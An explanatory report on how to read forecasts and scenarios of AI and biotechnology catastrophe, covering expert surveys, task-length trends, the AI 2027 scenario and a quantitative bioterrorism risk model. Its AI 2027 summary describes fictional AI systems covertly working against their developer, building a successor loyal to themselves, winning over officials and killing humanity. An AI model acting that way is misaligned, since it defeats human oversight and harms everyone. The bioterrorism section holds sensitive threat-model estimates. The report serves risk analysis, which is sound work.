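# Plausible negative scenarios from AI and biotechnology over the next decade, and how to weigh them against optimistic forecasts

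## What the scenarios cover and how their likelihood is expressed

Artificial intelligence (AI) and biotechnology could each cause harm on a very large scale, and they increasingly overlap because AI models now help biologists design and test living material. Researchers, companies and governments try to describe what could go wrong and estimate how likely it is. Their scenarios for late 2026 to 2036 include biological attacks planned with AI help, escapes of newly designed organisms, laboratory accidents, cyberattacks, infrastructure failures, and AI systems that act against human intentions and nobody can stop. Other scenarios involve slower damage, such as mass job losses, power held by very few people, and weaker democracies.

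People who forecast harm from AI often forecast benefits too. In early summer 2026, AI specialists in a regular survey called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) estimated the probabilities of AI disasters. A few weeks later, in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the same panel predicted longer lives and faster economic growth if AI advances quickly.

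### Where the two technologies stand

The strongest AI systems of December 2026 are large language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text, and companies increasingly run them as agents that work through long tasks with little supervision. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures the longest software tasks, in human working time, that a model can complete at least 80% of the time. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the record was 1.5 hours on April 20, 2026, and the median expert expected it to reach about 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On May 8 METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI systems also equal or beat the best human forecasters on standard prediction questions. In September, AI solved one of the Millennium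 Prize problems, a famous set of mathematical problems. Top forecasters had given this a 5% chance of happening within the year when they made their predictions in the summer.

Part of this speed may come from AI itself. METR concluded in November that progress at the AI company Anthropic, measured by scores on well-specified tests, was very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because AI models help with the research. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks there making the estimate. But according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Anthropic withheld the most important data as proprietary, so outsiders cannot check it.

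Biologists can read, write and increasingly design genetic material. They read it with sequencing machines, which determine the order of the chemical letters in DNA. Sequencing the first human genome took an international project more than a decade, but a well-equipped laboratory can now sequence one in days. They write it by ordering DNA molecules from companies that assemble them to a specified sequence. Design, the newest of these abilities, relies on biological design tools, which are AI models that learn from biological data to predict or design proteins, genes or genomes. Teran notes in *A Critical Moment for AIxBio Safety and Security* that ordinary-language interfaces now let people without deep technical training use such tools, and that language models outperform human virologists on expert-level questions. Those questions test knowledge, which is only part of what laboratory work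 takes. Automated laboratories that run experiments for remote customers also reduce the need for hands-on training, and Teran thinks they may allow research with no human in the loop within a decade. A shortage of data is the main limit on progress, because better biological models will need far more measurements than anyone has collected so far.

### Stories and probabilities

A scenario describes how something could happen, while a forecast gives the probability of a defined event. Readers often mistake scenarios for forecasts, especially when they include dates. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described the arrival of superhuman AI in detail, with two different endings, and called their account one of many possible futures. They later added a note clarifying that 2027 had been their single most likely year for human-level AI, while their median dates were somewhat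 later. The two are consistent. For example, if somebody gives 5% to 2026, 20% to 2027, 15% to 2028 and spreads the other 60% thinly over later years, 2027 is the most likely single year, but the median falls after 2028.

A forecast also needs a threshold, a date and a condition for its probability to be meaningful. "Catastrophe" has no standard size in this field. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median LEAP expert gave a 62% probability to an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The same panel gave a 2% probability to an AI-caused catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2050. Both questions concern AI and run to 2050, so the difference in the size of the event accounts for nearly all of the gap between the two probabilities.

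Comparing surveys is even harder because they define catastrophe differently. Qazinform's *What catastrophes could AI cause by 2030?* describes a study in which 272 experts from 37 countries gave a 21% probability to catastrophic harm from AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks, assuming business as usual. That is seventy times the 0.3% that LEAP's experts give to an AI catastrophe by 2030. The 272 experts counted harm as catastrophic if it caused more than a million deaths, losses above $100 billion, or civilization-scale damage to things like democratic norms. One LEAP question sets the threshold at 50 deaths or about $100 billion in losses. A cyberattack that killed nobody could meet both definitions if it was expensive enough, so neither the 21% nor the 0.3% is a forecast of deaths.

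### From one year to ten

Some forecasters state an annual risk, the probability that an event happens in one given year, and others a cumulative risk over a longer period. To convert the first into the second, start with the chance that nothing happens. If the annual risk is p, a year passes safely with probability 1 - p, and n years in a row pass safely with probability (1 - p)^n. The chance of at least one event is whatever remains:

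cumulative risk = 1 - (1 - p)^n

A risk of 0.3% a year comes to 1 - 0.997^10, or about 3%, over ten years. A risk of 1.5% a year comes to 1 - 0.985^10, or about 14%. Adding up the annual risks gives 3% and 15%, which is close enough for small risks and short periods. Over a century, however, adding 1.5% a year gives an impossible 150%, while the formula gives 78%.

The formula is exact only if the annual rate stays constant and the years are independent. Those conditions fit a lottery much better than a changing technology, because next year's tools will differ from this year's. When the rate changes, one has to multiply the chances of getting through each year. If the annual risk climbs in equal steps from 0.3% in the first year to 1.5% in the tenth, the ten-year risk is about 8.7%, almost three times what a constant 0.3% would give.

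Actual forecasts show the same pattern. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduced the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a dashboard on which four leading AI models estimate the risk of disasters. In September 2026, their median probability for an AI-caused catastrophe that kills at least 10% of humanity was 0.01% within 12 months, 0.47% by the end of 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. Extending the first year's rate would miss nearly all of this risk, giving only about 0.04% by the end of 2030. The published figures imply an average rate of about 0.14% a year from late 2027 through 2030, 0.29% from then until 2050, and 0.14% for the rest of the century. These rates are rough because they are calculated from medians of the four models' answers.

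There are other reasons why the years are not independent. A dangerous tool that becomes public in 2028 is still public in 2029, so bad years can cluster. A disaster can also make later years safer. Some LEAP forecasters expect that smaller "warning events" would lead governments to impose protective rules before anything killed a tenth of humanity. Uncertainty about the rate also links the years, but it makes little difference over a decade. Someone who thinks 0.3% and 1.5% are equally likely to be the true annual rate should average the two ten-year results, which gives 8.5%, while applying the formula to the average rate gives 8.6%. For the period to 2036, a wrong guess about how fast the rate is changing causes a much larger error.

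### Conditions, medians and ranges

A conditional forecast gives the probability of an event on the assumption that something else has happened. The overall probability is the sum of the conditional probabilities, each weighted by the chance of its condition. For example, if an event has a 10% chance when AI advances rapidly and a 1% chance otherwise, and rapid progress has a 14% chance, the event's overall chance is 0.14 × 10% + 0.86 × 1%, or about 2.3%. Quoting the 10% without its condition would overstate the risk more than fourfold.

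A conditional forecast also does not isolate a cause. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of a party that tends to win elections when the economy is already bad. "The economy will be poor if they win" can then be a correct forecast even though the party does no harm. Similarly, a world with rapid AI progress may also have more intense rivalry between states or looser regulation, and these would account for part of any extra risk. The Forecasting Research Institute therefore says that its scenario questions only "partially" identify the risk that rapid progress adds. Conditional figures from AI forecasters such as AIRO's call for further caution, because AI models did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the institute tested them about a year ago.

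Surveys summarize many answers as one number, usually the median (the middle answer) or the mean (the average). For small probabilities, the choice can greatly change the reported result. If five people answer 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 5% and 40%, the median is 1% and the mean is 9.3%. Using the median limits the effect of a careless outlier, but it also hides the fact that one person in five is seriously alarmed. Different people can give the median answer to different questions, so a panel's medians may not be consistent with one another, as one person's beliefs should be.

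A credible interval is the range that a forecaster believes contains the true value with a stated probability. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked economists for US growth over the five years to 2030 if AI progress is rapid. The median answer was 3.3% a year, with a one-in-ten chance of less than 1.2% and a one-in-ten chance of more than 5.5%. This 80% interval describes how unsure a typical economist is. When the researchers pooled everyone's distributions to include disagreement between economists, the interval widened to 1.2–6.4%.

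Forecast dates also need careful reading. LEAP asked when most of its members would agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, which it defined as a system that outperforms strong professionals at nearly all non-physical work and costs at most five times as much as they do. The median expert gave an 80% chance of AGI arriving before 2100. Assuming it does, the median expert's date was 2050, with a 25% chance of it arriving before 2039 and a 25% chance of it arriving after 2065. The overall chance of AGI by 2050 is therefore about 40% (half of 80%), rather than 50%.

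### The panel and its rapid scenario

LEAP began in June 2025 as a three-year project of the Forecasting Research Institute. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts, made up of 76 computer scientists, 76 AI industry staff, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy, many of them at think tanks. Only 20 of the industry members work for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia, so the panel's medians mostly reflect the views of people outside those companies. Sixty superforecasters, who are generalists with a proven record in forecasting tournaments, and about 1,400 members of the public answer alongside the experts.

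Many LEAP questions depend on how capable AI is by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario AI is a capable assistant to human workers, and in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. Karger and colleagues, who used three such scenarios with a separate sample, give concrete examples:

| Scenario for 2030 | Research and writing | Software | Physical work |
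|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | Literature reviews at the level of a capable PhD student | Half of the freelance jobs that take an experienced person a day | Robots unload dishwashers in some homes |
| Moderate | Automated laboratories make rapid advances in solar cells | Almost all freelance jobs that take five days | Robots do dishes at human speed; robotaxis drive anywhere people can |
| Rapid | Years of research shrink to months or days; books of Pulitzer Prize quality | Better than every freelance engineer | Robots can help in any home or factory |

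A capability counts only if AI can provide it as cheaply and reliably as people do today, whether or not anyone adopts it. The scenarios combine abilities that may advance at different speeds, so respondents had to pick the one that matched best overall.

The 23% figure that circulates for the rapid scenario comes from LEAP's first round in 2025. It is the panel's prediction of the share of its own members who, at the end of 2030, would choose "rapid" as the best description, not the probability of rapid progress. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, by the pseudonymous blogger titotal, shows how much the two can differ. Suppose a member believes that rapid progress has a 23% chance, and expects 90% of colleagues to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% if it does not. That member should predict a share of about 36%. Under the same assumptions, a predicted share of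 23% would correspond to a believed probability of only about 4%. At least one superforecaster admitted to having misread the question, and others probably did too, so nobody can convert the 23% back into what the experts believed. The institute has since corrected the wording of its report. It asked about the timing of the rapid scenario again in spring 2026, but its summary of that round gives no new figure.

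A survey by Karger and colleagues, run between October 2025 and February 2026, comes closest to providing a usable probability. On average, economists gave the rapid scenario a 14.0% chance, superforecasters 12.6% and the public 18.1%. Even these respondents were estimating the chance that a panel of experts would pick that scenario.

These numbers all predate most of 2026 and are more likely to be too low than too high. Todd (2026) compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of AI progress in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most, though AI experts had underestimated it too. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, LEAP's members raised their expectations of AI's impact by 2040, superforecasters more than experts. But the rapid scenario also requires robots that can work in any home,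 and a mathematical proof is weak evidence about progress in robotics. The surprises of 2026 justify a figure above 14%, but they don't establish how much higher it should be.

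## How a dated scenario is written

Writers of dated scenarios try to describe how an outcome with a given probability, such as a 14% chance of rapid AI progress, could come about. They choose a measured trend, extend it into the future, and decide which point on it corresponds to each milestone, such as an AI system that can replace a company's programmers. Then they work out what each milestone would make possible and how companies and governments would react. Where a lot depends on one decision, they may write more than one continuation.

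*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, follows all of these steps. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote it one period at a time until they reached an ending, then scrapped the draft and started again. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which players act as companies and governments, and on comments from more than 100 people. US Vice President JD Vance read the scenario, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

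### From a trend to a date

For 2025 and 2026, "AI 2027" mostly extends straight-line trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. It measures computing power in floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic. Training GPT-3 took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, and training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25. In the story, a fictional American company called OpenBrain trains a model with 10^27 FLOP in late 2025 and is building data centers that can train one with 10^28, 500 times as much as GPT-4 needed.

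Another trend is the length of the software tasks that AI can complete. METR found that it doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2024 and every four months after that. If the doubling time stays at d months, a length of L today becomes L × 2^(t/d) after t months. METR's May 2026 result was 3.1 hours at 80% reliability. A month of human work is about 167 hours, which is 5.75 doublings longer. The task length would reach a month of work in April 2028 if it doubled every four months, and in September 2029 if it doubled every seven.

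The doublings may also speed up. If the next one takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, AI reaches month-long tasks in November 2027. All the doublings together would take no more than 4 / (1 - 0.9) = 40 months, so the curve passes every possible task length by a fixed date. The choice of curve can therefore account for much of the drama in a forecast. Kokotajlo and colleagues gave some probability to both constant and shrinking doubling times. They also said they had nearly finished writing before METR published its chart, so the chart supports their dates but was not the basis for them.

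The next step is to attach milestones to the trend. The authors placed a "superhuman coder", an AI that does the coding of a company's best engineer faster and more cheaply, in March 2027. They thought AI might by then complete tasks that take a skilled person years. Nobody knows what task length would show that AI can replace programmers. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, doubted that any finite length would be enough. They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers' work, because it is clearer what speedup full automation would imply.

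For later milestones, *AI 2027* estimates how long human researchers would need on their own, then shortens the time to allow for AI's help. Work that would take people five years takes six months if AI makes it go ten times as fast. On this basis, it forecasts an AI better than any human researcher by August 2027 and superintelligence, an AI much better than the best human at every mental task, by December. It says events in 2027 could plausibly move up to five times faster or slower.

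The speedup has limits even in the story. In March 2027 OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of its model Agent-3, which do the work of 50,000 of the best human coders at 30 times human speed. Algorithms improve only four times as fast as before, because chips for experiments are still scarce. Algorithms account for only about half of AI progress. The other half comes from growth in computing power, which continues at its usual rate, so a tenfold speedup in algorithms would make AI as a whole advance only about five times as fast.

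### From capabilities to reactions

Once the authors had decided what each model could do, they asked who would want it and who would fear it. Agent-2 is nearly as good at hacking as the best humans, and OpenBrain can run thousands of copies, so American officials see a weapon and Chinese spies steal it. Kokotajlo and colleagues give this chain of events:

| Date in the story | What AI can do | Speed of algorithmic progress, compared with people alone | Reactions |
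|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 automates routine coding | 1.5 times | Rivals release similar models |
| January–February 2027 | Agent-2 almost matches the best research engineers | 3 times | China steals Agent-2; the US replies with cyberattacks |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 outperforms every human coder | 4 times | OpenBrain keeps Agent-3 to itself |
| June–July 2027 | Copies of Agent-3 do most of the research | 10 times | OpenBrain releases a cheaper version, and the public dislikes it |
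| August 2027 | AI dominates AI research | 25 times | The Pentagon plans strikes on Chinese data centers |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 outperforms every human AI researcher | 50 times | The safety team suspects Agent-4 of working against the company |
| October 2027 | OpenBrain depends on Agent-4 | – | Somebody leaks the suspicions; the government joins a committee to oversee OpenBrain |

The reactions are harder to extrapolate than the technology, and tabletop exercises partly make up for this. AI Futures Project, the nonprofit that produced *AI 2027*, has run its exercise more than 30 times with 8 to 14 players each time, according to its *About Us* page. Play starts in April 2027 of the story because the organizers feel that is the last point "anywhere close to a robust prediction". All of the games include cyberattacks, and most end with superintelligence. China invades Taiwan in some,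 and a few escalate to a world war. The exercises show which moves AI researchers and congressional staff find believable, but 30 games among invited players are weak evidence of how often real governments would make them.

### Two endings

The story splits in October 2027. The evidence against Agent-4 is inconclusive, the leading Chinese company is two months behind, and the oversight committee has to decide whether OpenBrain may keep using the model.

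In the "race" ending of the AI Futures Project's scenario, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. Agent-4 then designs a successor, Agent-5, which is loyal to Agent-4 rather than the company. Agent-5 wins over officials with excellent advice and ordinary lobbying. In 2028 the US and China let their AI systems run a huge military and industrial buildup. The two countries make peace in 2029 by replacing both systems with a shared one, Consensus-1, but the old systems have designed it to serve their own goals. In mid-2030 Consensus-1 decides that people are in its way and kills nearly everyone.

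In the "slowdown" ending, OpenBrain establishes that Agent-4 is working against it and shuts the model down, and humans stay in control. The authors wrote this branch second, asking what would most likely keep people in charge from the same starting point. They don't recommend it as a plan. In July 2026, they instead called for delaying superintelligence until 2040.

Biological weapons come up repeatedly in the story. In late 2025, Agent-1 could already give terrorists substantial help in designing them, though OpenBrain assures the government that the model will refuse. In July 2027, outside testers retrain the cheaper version of Agent-3 on public biological data and find that it could give amateurs effective help with a weapon. No attack follows, because OpenBrain keeps the model on its own servers, where it refuses such requests. In October, the newspaper story about Agent-4 cites tests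 that show extreme bioweapons abilities. In the race ending, Consensus-1 uses biological weapons for the killing in 2030. It already controls the economy, the armed forces and most of politics by then, so it doesn't need the weapons to gain power.

Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin (2025), in *My response to AI 2027*, thinks this last step is much less certain than *AI 2027* makes it look, because defenders would also have powerful technology and therefore far better defenses than today's. This is a strong objection to scenarios in which an attacker surprises a world that still runs its own defenses, but a weaker one to the race ending, where Consensus-1 runs nearly everything the defenders would need. There are better grounds for doubting the earlier steps, in which two rival governments hand that much control to AI.

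### The cost of detail

Details make a scenario easier to picture and less likely to come true. The probability of a chain of events is the product of the probabilities of its steps, each taken on the assumption that the earlier ones have happened. The race ending needs roughly seven steps:

1. AI automates coding.
2. Automated research leads to superintelligence.
3. The resulting system has goals that nobody intended.
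4. Tests fail to prove it.
5. The people in charge keep using the system.
6. They let it run industry and weapons.
7. It turns on them.

If each of the seven steps has an 80% chance, the whole chain has a 21% chance (0.8^7). At 90% a step it would be 48%, and at 70% only 8%, so modest disagreements about each step lead to a large disagreement about the result. Real scenarios also contain steps with far lower odds. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland recalls giving perhaps a 10% or 20% chance to the particular goals the AI has in the story. Adding one step at 15% reduces the 21% to about 3%.

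Defenders of such scenarios can reply that the exact route doesn't matter much, because an AI with some other unintended goal could be just as dangerous. The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) explores one variation, in which OpenBrain has two American rivals only a month behind it. If there were five independent routes to the same disaster, each with a 21% chance of happening, the chance of at least one happening would be 1 − 0.79^5, or 69%.

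But the routes are unlikely to be independent, because most stories of AI takeover begin the same way. Suppose all five share the first four steps, which together have a chance of 0.8^4, or 41%, and differ only in the last three, which have a 51% chance on each route. The chance of disaster is then 0.41 × (1 - 0.49^5), or about 40%. Adding a hundred more routes could not raise it above 41%, because every route fails if a shared step fails, for example if AI never automates research. The attempts can also affect one another, since people who catch an AI system trying one route will probably guard the others better. So arguing about the shared early steps is more useful than counting routes.

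### Sets of scenarios without a prediction

Some organizations avoid the problem by describing several futures and predicting none of them. *Advanced AI Possible Futures*, published in July 2025 by the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank in Brussels, describes five. To choose what to vary, CFG's staff listed 25 factors that could change important policy or investment decisions, then kept nine that were as independent of each other as possible. They left out job losses because these depend largely on how autonomous AI becomes, and public backlash because it matters mainly through its effects on other things, such as the chance of a treaty.

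CFG turned the remaining nine into yes-or-no questions:

- Can AI agents reliably do routine office tasks?
- Can AI speed up AI research at least threefold?
- Do safeguards prevent large-scale misuse?
- Does anyone know how to keep AI to its developers' goals once people can no longer judge its work?
- Is the US less than a year ahead of China?
- Is one developer at least a year ahead of all others?
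- Can anyone download very powerful models?
- Have the American and Chinese governments both launched huge projects to win the race?
- Have at least 20 countries and regions, including the US, the EU and China, agreed to binding limits?

Nine such questions have 512 (2^9) possible sets of answers. The staff discarded combinations they considered contradictory, implausible or irrelevant, and sorted the rest into about ten types before settling on the final scenarios. This is called morphological analysis. One type combines AI-driven research, a narrow American lead and no treaty, which makes conflict between the US and China more likely.

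CFG left out futures in which very powerful models are free to download and nobody misuses them on a large scale. It called these futures plausible but less useful to policymakers. So if three of five scenarios in a set like this go badly, that doesn't mean the chance of a bad outcome is 60%. CFG also ruled out an all-out race between the two governments without automated AI research, a guess about politics that others might not share.

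The UK Government Office for Science has used the same method for scenarios set in 2030, as CFG notes. Its first set, from 2023, varied five uncertainties: how capable AI becomes, who owns and controls it, how safe it is, how widely people use it, and how countries get along. The latest version, *AI Scenarios 2030*, dates from June 2026. A ministry can test a planned law against each future in such a set and see where it fails. But if the law helps in two futures and does harm in a third, the ministry still needs probabilities to decide whether to pass it.

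### Grading the story

Dates let readers check a scenario against events and learn from its errors. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026) compares the AI 2027 scenario with what happened and estimates that measurable progress was about 65% as fast as predicted. The best score on a common programming test in mid-2025 was 74.5%, compared with a predicted 85%. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion in the scenario. The scenario had the leading company three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but the real lead among American companies was two months at most.

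The authors' grade for task length depends on which of their curves is used. AI progressed at 1.04 times the predicted pace when measured against a typical run of their 2025 model, but at 0.66 times when measured against the curve they originally published, which contained an error.

By August 2026, Lifland and colleagues had raised the overall grade to between 70% and 90%. Part of the increase may have come from removing older predictions from the calculation, including the programming scores that had fallen short. They also judged a political prediction to be a miss, because they saw no sign that China had started to merge its AI companies into a national project, as it does in the story in mid-2026. The scenario has so far done better on technology than on politics. Its most important claims have yet to be tested, because they concern 2027 and later, when AI is supposed to speed up its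 own development.

The authors' dates have moved a lot since. They now track the "automated coder", an AI so useful that the leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for it from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August he moved it again, to November 2027. Halstead's median was then January 2029. Lifland's was January 2030, and he gave a one-in-ten chance that it would come after October 2070. The three work together and use the same model, but their medians differed by more than two years, and their estimates of how late it might come differed by decades.

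On November 10, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved their forecasts earlier again in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, mainly because of METR's estimate of how fast Anthropic is progressing. They expect that in 2027 a company will probably have AI systems so good at research that it would choose them over the best human team working without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all mental work before 2028. They calculate that AI accounts for a 1.7-fold speedup, a level that comes five months later in *AI 2027*. Even in their most aggressive August forecast, a speedup that large by November had less than a 4% chance.

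They checked the new dates with several methods. Simple extrapolations mostly gave the second half of 2027, with one giving mid-2028, and their full model gave February 2027 when they kept only the runs that matched METR's figure. Several of the methods use data from Anthropic, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. METR would not be surprised by a true overall speedup anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. The authors have only tentative explanations for why their model was so wrong in August. Still, a surprise this large is a good reason to take early dates more seriously than most people did in the summer.

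All of these dates are conditional forecasts. Since August, the authors have assumed that companies develop AI as fast as the technology allows, without any deliberate slowdown, though they are campaigning for one. Anyone who thinks a slowdown has a real chance of happening has reason to give 2027 a lower overall probability than the authors give it under their assumption.

### What the forecasting methods lack

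In April 2026 the research organization RAND published a review, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026). AI models did most of the drafting, and the researchers directed and checked the work. The review found that surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power had all moved toward earlier dates. In a large 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than in a survey the year before. The median for the full automation of labor was 2116, which is 69 years later even though the two milestones sound similar. Changing only the wording of a question can shift an answer by 10 to 15 years.

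Sarma and colleagues think the case for earlier dates is stronger because forecasts made with different methods have all moved toward them. But the methods are less independent than they seem. People who answer surveys, trade on prediction markets and build models all follow the same test results and news, so one misleading trend could shift all their forecasts together.

The review also describes problems that affect nearly every forecast number. Too few forecasts have come due for anyone to know which forecasters to trust. AI models often reach the top of the leading tests within two years, after which the tests no longer measure progress. Outsiders can't track the newest models' abilities as they develop, and no independent body routinely checks the most influential forecasting models. Forecasts can also change the outcomes they predict, for example when a politician reads a warning and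 acts on it.

RAND advises using AI forecasts the way defense planners use scenarios for a war over Taiwan, which they prepare for without first agreeing on how likely it is. It also advises governments to decide in advance which events will make them revise their plans. Its suggested triggers include AI that independently completes software projects lasting several weeks, and AI that automates more than half of AI research. This advice is sensible for minor preparations, but drastic ones, such as delaying a useful technology for years, are hard to justify without at least a rough probability.

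The inputs to a forecast go out of date quickly. The eighth round of the LEAP survey ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026, and METR published its 3.1-hour result three days before the survey closed. That result alone accounted for more than four-fifths of the increase in task length that the median expert had expected by the end of the year.

In the same round, the Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would be able to do eight-hour tasks. The median answer was 2030 for experts, 2028 for superforecasters and 2037 for the public. If task length doubles every four to seven months from METR's May result, it will reach eight hours between October 2026 and February 2027. Extrapolating from a single result is risky, because the record jumps whenever a company releases a strong model and then stays flat for a while. But the experts' date of 2030 would be right only if the doubling time lengthened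 to around three years.

The panel's longer forecasts had changed much less. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, 74% of the participants who answered both times moved by no more than one point on a ten-point scale of AI's expected impact by 2040. The superforecasters' median date for AGI, if it comes this century, was 2047, and the experts' was 2050. Both are about two decades later than the dates Lifland and colleagues now consider likely. Different definitions and assumptions explain some of the difference. LEAP counts AGI only if it is on sale at a limited cost and most of the panel agrees that it exists. The AI Futures Project includes systems that a company uses only internally, and it assumes that nobody slows development. The panel also answered six months before METR published its estimate of Anthropic's speedup.

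## How an attack pathway becomes an annual probability

The seven-step calculation for the race ending gave every step the same made-up probability. Risk analysts try to find evidence for each step separately. They start from a threat model, which describes who could cause a harm and which steps must succeed for it to happen, and then estimate how many people would get through each step. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (2025), Righetti, a researcher at the AI policy nonprofit GovAI, built such a model for one threat, an epidemic started deliberately by one to five people who aren't taking orders from a state or a terrorist organization.

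He counts an outbreak as an epidemic if it kills more than 10,000 people within three years. His central estimate of the annual risk is 0.15%, with a 90% credible interval of 0.02% to 1.4%. If AI crossed two capability thresholds and nobody added safeguards, the risk would rise to about 1.0% (0.15% to 13%), and expected deaths would rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. Over ten years, a constant annual risk of 0.15% adds up to 1.5%, and one of 1.0% adds up to about 10%.

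### The six parameters

The model multiplies six numbers:

expected deaths a year = people × share able × share not stopped × share who try × chance of spread × deaths

The first four differ between people with a PhD in laboratory biology, people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering (science graduates), and everyone else who could pay for the attempt.

| Parameter | Biology PhDs | Science graduates | Everyone else | Main evidence |
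|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million | Degree and wealth statistics |
| Share able to make a known virus | 20% | 1% | 0.1% | Expert estimates and a forecasting survey |
| Share not stopped | 65% | 26% | 26% | Records of past plots |
| Share who try in a given year | 0.3 per million | 0.03 per million | 0.01 per million | Past plots and other rare violence |
| Chance that a release becomes an epidemic | 20% | 20% | 20% | Private conversations with experts |
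| Deaths in an epidemic | 2.5 million | 2.5 million | 2.5 million | History of natural epidemics |

The number of people is the estimate with the best data. About 2,600 Americans earn a relevant PhD each year. Righetti multiplied this by 16, the number of past graduating classes whose skills still count, by 0.6, the share of people with enough money, and by 3.5 to scale the US figure to the world. That gives roughly 90,000, and he settled on 150,000 after checking private estimates.

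Experts disagree strongly about what share of people could make a virus, even in a working laboratory where nobody interferes. An earlier panel of 12 gave highly skilled people a 55–75% chance and novices at most 5%. A survey of 46 specialists and 22 superforecasters, run with the Forecasting Research Institute, implies about 11% for PhDs and 1% for science graduates, because many people would give up within months. Controlled trials can measure this share directly.

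One database gives a starting point for estimating the share of plots that are not stopped. It lists 48 attempts by individuals to obtain a biological weapon, 10 of which succeeded. He adjusted such figures upward because anyone who has already managed the laboratory work is probably more capable than the average plotter. Analysts who skip this adjustment underestimate the probability of long chains of steps.

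The share who try, meaning they spend at least a month on the project, is much harder to estimate. Righetti found about two cases in 30 years in which science graduates might have tried to start an epidemic if they could, or 0.01 per million people a year. Americans' attempts to assassinate their president are about ten times as common. Public records omit plots that the police stopped quietly. For one toxin, the records include about one US case every three years, but some specialists Righetti interviewed thought the true rate was above ten a year.

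The 20% chance of spread comes from three guesses: a 40% chance that at least one known virus would work, a 50% chance that the attacker picks one that does, and an 80% chance that it then spreads widely. These multiply to 16%, which he rounds up. He publishes less of his reasoning here because the details could help an attacker, so outsiders can check this parameter least. The death toll estimate can draw on centuries of natural epidemics, although nobody knows whether a deliberate one would resemble them.

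### Multiplying it out

Each group's chance of producing an attack in a given year is the product of its first four numbers:

- Biology PhDs: 150,000 × 20% × 65% × 0.3 per million = 0.59%
- Science graduates: 20 million × 1% × 26% × 0.03 per million = 0.16%
- Everyone else: 200 million × 0.1% × 26% × 0.01 per million = 0.05%

Together these add up to about 0.8% a year. A fifth of those attacks would start an epidemic, which gives 0.16%, close to the published 0.15%. Almost three-quarters of this risk comes from the PhDs, the smallest group by far.

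The summary table at the front of Righetti's report mislabels the third parameter. It lists 67%, 33% and 33% as the share who "would still be caught or stopped", but in the section on that parameter Righetti defines it as a success rate, gives 65%, 26% and 26%, and multiplies by those figures directly. The error doesn't affect the baseline result, because the summary figures multiply to about 0.17% on either reading. In the raised case, they give 1.4% if read as success rates and 2.4% if read as failure rates. The section's own figures give 1.1%, the closest match to his unrounded result of 1.05%. Righetti also mentions 50% for science graduates at one point, and using that for both groups without a PhD would give about 2%.

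### Why medians don't multiply

The published results come from a Monte Carlo simulation. For each parameter, Righetti specified a range of possible values and how likely each is. A computer drew one value at random for every parameter, multiplied them together, and repeated this 100,000 times. The central estimate is the median result, and the interval covers the middle 90% of results.

Multiplying the median inputs does not necessarily give the median result. For example, if two independent quantities are each equally likely to be 1, 2 or 9, both have a median of 2, and the product of those medians is 4. The nine possible products are 1, 2, 2, 4, 9, 9, 18, 18 and 81, and their median is 9. Similarly, the median of a total across groups generally differs from the sum of the groups' medians.

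The tables also mix medians with averages. The 2.5 million deaths are an average, which a few enormous epidemics pull up. If deaths follow the skewed lognormal distribution he uses for most inputs, his range of 0.1 to 10 million has a median of about 1 million. Mixing the two measures is why the published figure is 2,000, even though 0.15% of 2.5 million is 3,750.

The 2,000 and 14,000 "expected deaths" are medians of the simulated answers, but an insurer or a health ministry needs the average. If the simulated answers are roughly lognormal too, his intervals imply an average of 8,000 to 9,000 deaths a year at baseline and 60,000 to 80,000 in the raised case. The average annual risk would be a little under 0.4% at baseline and about 3% in the raised case, more than double the published medians.

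### What drives the increase

The first threshold is met when a controlled trial finds that AI raises the share of science graduates who can make a known virus by 10 percentage points. The second is met when a study finds that AI helps them write attack plans that a panel of national security judges rates as satisfactory. AI that meets both thresholds raises the number of people who could carry out an attack from 89,000 to 981,000. The risk rises only sevenfold because people with PhDs, who are the most likely to try, gain less from AI.

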